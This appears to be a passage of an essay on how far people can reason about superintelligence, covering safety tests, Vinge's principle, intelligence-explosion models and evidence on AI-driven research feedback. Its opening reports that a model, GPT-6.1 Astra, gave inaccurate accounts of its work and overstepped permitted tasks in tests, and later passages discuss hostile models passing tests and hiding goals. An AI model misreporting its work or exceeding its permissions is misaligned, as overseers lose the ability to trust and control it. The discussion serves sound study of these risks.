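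Tests do catch some faults. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

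This failed test is weak evidence of hostile goals. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to slack off when a task was difficult, and OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and caution. A model that had learnt to put finishing its work above everything else might overstep its permissions without having hostile goals. Suppose hostile models fail such tests half the time. If well-meaning models fail them 30% of the time, rather than 1%, a failure raises the probability that a model has hostile goals from 10% to only about 16%.

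The case shows that q was below 100% for whatever faults this model had, but not how far below, because nobody knows how many models with similar faults have passed. Even a reliable estimate of q for today's models might be too low for a superintelligence, which would probably be better at recognising tests and at deciding when to behave well.

### Asking a machine about evil

*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025), published in *Religious Studies*, considers whether AI could help to solve the problem of evil. Sceptical theists appeal to the limits of human understanding. A machine might not have those limits, so perhaps it could find out whether the fawn's suffering served a greater good. The paper argues that this wouldn't ultimately help, because any AI capable of it would probably be as opaque to us as the causal structure of the world, leaving us with a second alien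 intelligence in addition to God.

People can sometimes check an answer without understanding how a machine reached it, as they can check the factors of a number by multiplying them. If a machine pointed to some good that the fawn's suffering had made possible, people might be able to see that it was right. But if it reported that no such good existed, they would have to rely on the machine being honest as well as clever, and its record of honest answers to questions they could check might not prove that it was honest.

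The paper also argues that a correct explanation wouldn't be enough to defeat evils, because people would need a "relational understanding" of why God permitted them, which seems out of reach even for our post-human descendants. A bereaved father might believe a machine that told him God had a good reason to let his daughter die, and still feel that God owed him an answer.

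## How far can we reason about minds beyond our own?

People reason about superintelligence by imagining one, extrapolating from the humans and machines they know, or borrowing arguments about God. Each method works for only some questions.

### Imagining a machine

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Yet a machine that does this is easy to imagine, with a green light for programs that stop and a red one for those that don't, and the idea contains no obvious contradiction. Even great mathematicians had expected something similar to be possible. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Such a method would also have decided whether any given program stops, so none exists.

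The philosopher David Chalmers draws a distinction that helps explain such mistakes. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he calls a hypothesis *prima facie* conceivable for someone who can't rule it out by reasoning alone when she first considers it. It is *ideally* conceivable if reasoning alone couldn't rule it out even after ideal reflection. The halting machine is prima facie conceivable for most people, but it isn't ideally conceivable, because Turing's argument rules it out by reasoning alone.

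Philosophers disagree about whether ideal conceivability guarantees possibility, but prima facie conceivability clearly doesn't. People can imagine a newspaper reporting that a computer has found an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and they can just as easily imagine one reporting a proof that no such number exists. In both cases they mostly picture the newspaper. Truths of arithmetic could not have been false, so at least one of these reports describes something impossible.

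Pictures of a paperclip maximiser show factories spreading across the Earth, but not how the machine learnt chemistry or how its goal survived when it rewrote itself. If the idea contains a hidden contradiction, it is probably in details like these. Nobody is an ideal reasoner, so anyone who calls the paperclip maximiser ideally conceivable is predicting that no argument will ever refute it. A precise definition, such as the one Hutter gave for AIXI, supports that prediction much better than a vivid picture does.

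Failing to imagine something is also weak evidence that it is impossible. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates, and many found a geometry without it absurd. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami described models in which the parallel postulate is false and the others are true. Some people find it just as hard to conceive of a brilliant mind that cares only about paperclips, perhaps because every brilliant mind they know of is human.

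### Vinge's principle

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to *Vinge's Principle*, in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If Deep Blue plays chess better than you do, you can't always predict its next move, because if you could, you could play as well as it does by making that move yourself.

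The word "always" is necessary, because a beginner can predict a champion's move when only one move is legal. One reader of Arbital objected that a person could predict Deep Blue by doing its calculations on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, day and night, a person would need about 68,000 years to work out a move that the computer chose in three minutes. The principle is therefore about what people can work out in time and without a machine, because someone with a second copy of a program can often predict the first by giving the copy the same position.

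The principle also does not imply that humans could never understand a superintelligence. Grandmasters can often explain a computer's move after seeing it, just as students can follow proofs they could never have found.

Chess players can also be confident that Deep Blue will beat them, even if they don't know how it will do so. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you estimate the probability of each legal move. RandomBlue then chooses a move at random, using your probabilities. If you think there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will take your bishop, RandomBlue takes it 30% of the time.

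Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed the reason for it, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You expect Deep Blue to win because you know it is trying to win and is good at it, and your list of probabilities doesn't include that knowledge.

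### Unknown aims and unknown rules

Suppose now that you don't know the program's goal. It is equally likely to be winning or losing, the program achieves it 99% of the time, and there are no draws. The chance that the program wins is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is 50%. If it improves until it achieves its goal 99.9% of the time, the chance is still 50%. Greater skill makes the result easier to predict when you know a player's goal, but not when both goals are equally likely.

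People can try to infer an agent's goals from what it has done. Arbital suggests that if the result of an agent's past actions can be described simply, that result may be one of its goals. A program that has won 100 games is probably not trying to lose. But its goal may be to win, to please its owner, or to build up a reputation before losing one important game on purpose. These goals would lead to different behaviour only in situations that haven't come up yet.

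People may sometimes know more about an agent's means than about its final aim. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. But the explorers would have a finished machine to examine. To predict which means a machine will use before anyone has built it, they would need a view about which goals are likely, and therefore a measure over goals.

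Predictions about chess also depend on knowing the rules. A novice can't guess the best chess program's moves, but as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, she knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. People don't have a complete list of the moves open to an agent in the wider world. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century seeing the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. She might not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it depends on facts about gases that nobody had discovered yet.

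Arbital infers that people may be unable to put a low upper limit on what a superintelligence could achieve. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would achieve a great deal. Undiscovered facts may also rule out plans that look feasible today. No undiscovered fact about gases or psychology would let a program solve the halting problem.

### The missing exponent

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. A simple model shows what he left out. Let I be a machine's intelligence on some scale, and suppose it improves itself at the rate

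dI/dt = cI^k.

Here c is a positive constant, and k determines how much each gain in intelligence speeds up the next one. If I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, the results are:

| k | Intelligence after t years | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.50 | 2.00 | 11 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2.00 | infinite | no value |

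Growth is exponential when k is 1 and slower when k is below 1. When k is above 1, growth is explosive, meaning that I becomes infinite in a finite time. With these numbers, that takes 1/(k − 1) years, or ten years if k is 1.1. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

In all four rows, machines keep designing better machines, as Good supposed, but an explosion occurs only in the last. We can't work out k from any definition of intelligence, and we may not be able to infer it from early observations either, since all four machines are between 1.5 and 2 after six months.

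Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar model, in which the rate of improvement equals "optimization power" (roughly, the effort that goes into improving the machine) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the machine is to improve). *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) shows that growth depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, k is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear.

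Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes k equal to 2. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a machine in that model needs 7.5 months to double its intelligence. By 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and its intelligence would become infinite at month 18.

Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, and the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale. If intelligence doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the same progress is exponential on one scale and linear on the other. An explosion in which intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time depends less on the scale, because the logarithm becomes infinite at the same time.

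Benthall argues that machines couldn't easily improve their own predictions by rewriting their software. No calculation can be more accurate than a perfect one, no program can run faster than its hardware allows, and better data have to come from outside. He concedes that this isn't decisive. These are upper limits, and he doesn't estimate how far below them a machine would start.

### Evidence about feedback

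Thorstad thinks sustained explosive growth is improbable, though not physically impossible. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Bottlenecks are another reason. If a job has ten steps of equal length and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the whole job is only ten times faster.

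He also warns against extending a curve just because it has fitted so far. A model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued in the same way. The population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad argues that Bostrom misread the history of computing. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement kept getting easier. But between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more. Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and compared Turing with an average human. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing can't show what would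 happen over many rounds of self-improvement.

Another of his arguments is weaker. He says that exponential increases in computing power have produced at most linear gains in performance, and gives chess ratings as an example. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above her opponent scores about ten times as much as he does, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially.

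Progress can also continue without slowing as ideas become harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. That could happen if AI systems did the research, because improving the systems would have the same effect as adding researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback in its model.

Better algorithms can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they also make AI systems more capable of contributing to research. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4% and makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The total effect is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. This total corresponds to k, and because it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If AI systems became twice as useful for research,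 the total would be 1.2, and the growth rate would rise without additional people or hardware. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

They roughly estimate the real figures using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

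Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They also think it is getting stronger and don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the last eight points produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and also came entirely from those eight points, the recent figure would be about 9%.

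In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple economic simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

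Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". He was rejecting the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. His statement is now hard to accept if it is applied to the weaker claim that AI progress will speed itself up for a few years. Cunningham and colleagues themselves describe "growth spurts" that end when one kind of improvement runs out. For example, if software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency.

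### When an argument about God applies to a machine

An argument about God applies to a superintelligence if it relies only on features that a finite, manufactured agent would share. We can test this by substituting the machine for God in each premise. An argument that relies on God having created everything does not apply. One that relies on a large gap in understanding between an agent and its observers may still apply. Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism depends on such a gap.

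Danaher mentions an objection to sceptical theism that also applies to claims about superintelligence. The philosopher Rob Lovering argues that sceptical theists undermine every argument for God's existence, because all such arguments rely on some claim about what God would do. Similarly, someone who says that a superintelligence's choices are completely beyond human understanding can't also say that it would probably seize resources.

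Some premises about God are true of a machine only in a weaker form, so the conclusion must be weaker too. God is supposed to know more than we do about everything, so we might not understand his reasons for any action. A chess program surpasses us only at chess, which may keep us from understanding why it moved its rook, but not why it crashed.

If a logically valid argument has premises that are true of the machine, its conclusion must be true of it too. A probabilistic argument needs a further check, because new evidence can undermine it even when its premises are true. Engineers can gather more evidence about a program by copying it, pausing it or giving it the same test a thousand times, which nobody can do with God. So even if sceptical theists are right that we can't judge God's purposes from what we see, testers may be able to learn something about a machine's purposes.

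Hume objected to the argument from design that people have seen houses built but have never seen a universe made. Nobody has seen a superintelligence either, so his objection has some force against confident predictions about one. It has less force here than against theology, because people have studied computers, training methods and human planning, and a superintelligence might have a lot in common with these.

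### "The Rapture of the nerds"

Other people compare belief in superintelligence with religion to dismiss it. One popular joke calls the singularity "the Rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to meet Christ. In a more academic version, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argue that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning based on faith instead of good reasons. Danaher's comparison is much narrower, and he doesn't mean it as ridicule.

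Some enthusiasts do sound religious. Thorstad quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that technology would make even death "a soluble problem". He also quotes a young Yudkowsky, who called reaching the singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. His early hopes and his later warnings both resemble religious teachings, but they can't both be right, so we can't use the resemblance to decide which to believe. An astronomer's prediction that an asteroid will destroy the Earth is also a prediction of the end of the world, and the sensible way to judge it is to check her calculation of the asteroid's orbit.

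The charge of fideism is more serious because it is about the reasons for a belief. But to support it, critics have to show that those reasons are inadequate, as Thorstad tries to do with the growth assumptions. If they succeed, calling the belief religious adds nothing to their criticism. The belief may still be true even if people hold it on faith.

People's motives matter when their confidence is used as evidence. If researchers expected a disaster only because they found stories about the end of the world exciting, a survey of their opinions would be very weak evidence, but their arguments would be no better or worse.

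### Can anyone test these claims?

A proof can settle claims about what follows from a definition or a set of assumptions. Critics also object that nobody can test claims about superintelligence, but this is true of only some of them. We can prove that no program can decide every halting question, and that growth is explosive in the model above when k is 2, without building a superintelligence or running an experiment. We need observations only to find out whether a real machine fits the assumptions.

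Observations could also settle how much AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish, such as how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances their AI systems produce. They would like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises people's productivity. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

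Some claims can be tested only by taking the risk they describe. The claim "The first superintelligence will kill everyone" would be false if the first superintelligence left people alive, but if it were true, nobody would be left to record the result. Claims about all-out nuclear war have a similar problem, and people assess them by studying single explosions, large fires and the climate. People can likewise study how current AI systems acquire and hide goals, although these systems may differ more from a superintelligence than a single nuclear explosion does from a nuclear war.

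Other claims are compatible with any possible observation. A prediction that superintelligence will arrive "some day" may come true, but no amount of waiting can refute it. Good's forecast could be refuted because it had a deadline, the end of the twentieth century. Someone might also claim that a friendly machine has hostile purposes that will never affect its behaviour or leave any trace in its workings. No observation could count for or against this claim, because the machine would look the same without those purposes.

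A claim can be compatible with every observation and still be testable. The hypothesis that a coin is fair doesn't rule out 1,000 heads in a row, but anyone who saw that should reject it, because the chance with a fair coin is about one in 10^301. We can test a claim using observations that it makes more or less likely than its rivals do. One failure doesn't refute the claim that hostile machines usually pass safety tests, but the claim becomes less plausible if most of them fail.

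A statement like "there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction" is harder to test. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can count how often superintelligence causes it. If about 10% of the other events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance have happened, that is a reason to take her seriously. But her record may come from forecasting elections and next year's AI models, and her skill at those may not extend to an event unlike any she has forecast.
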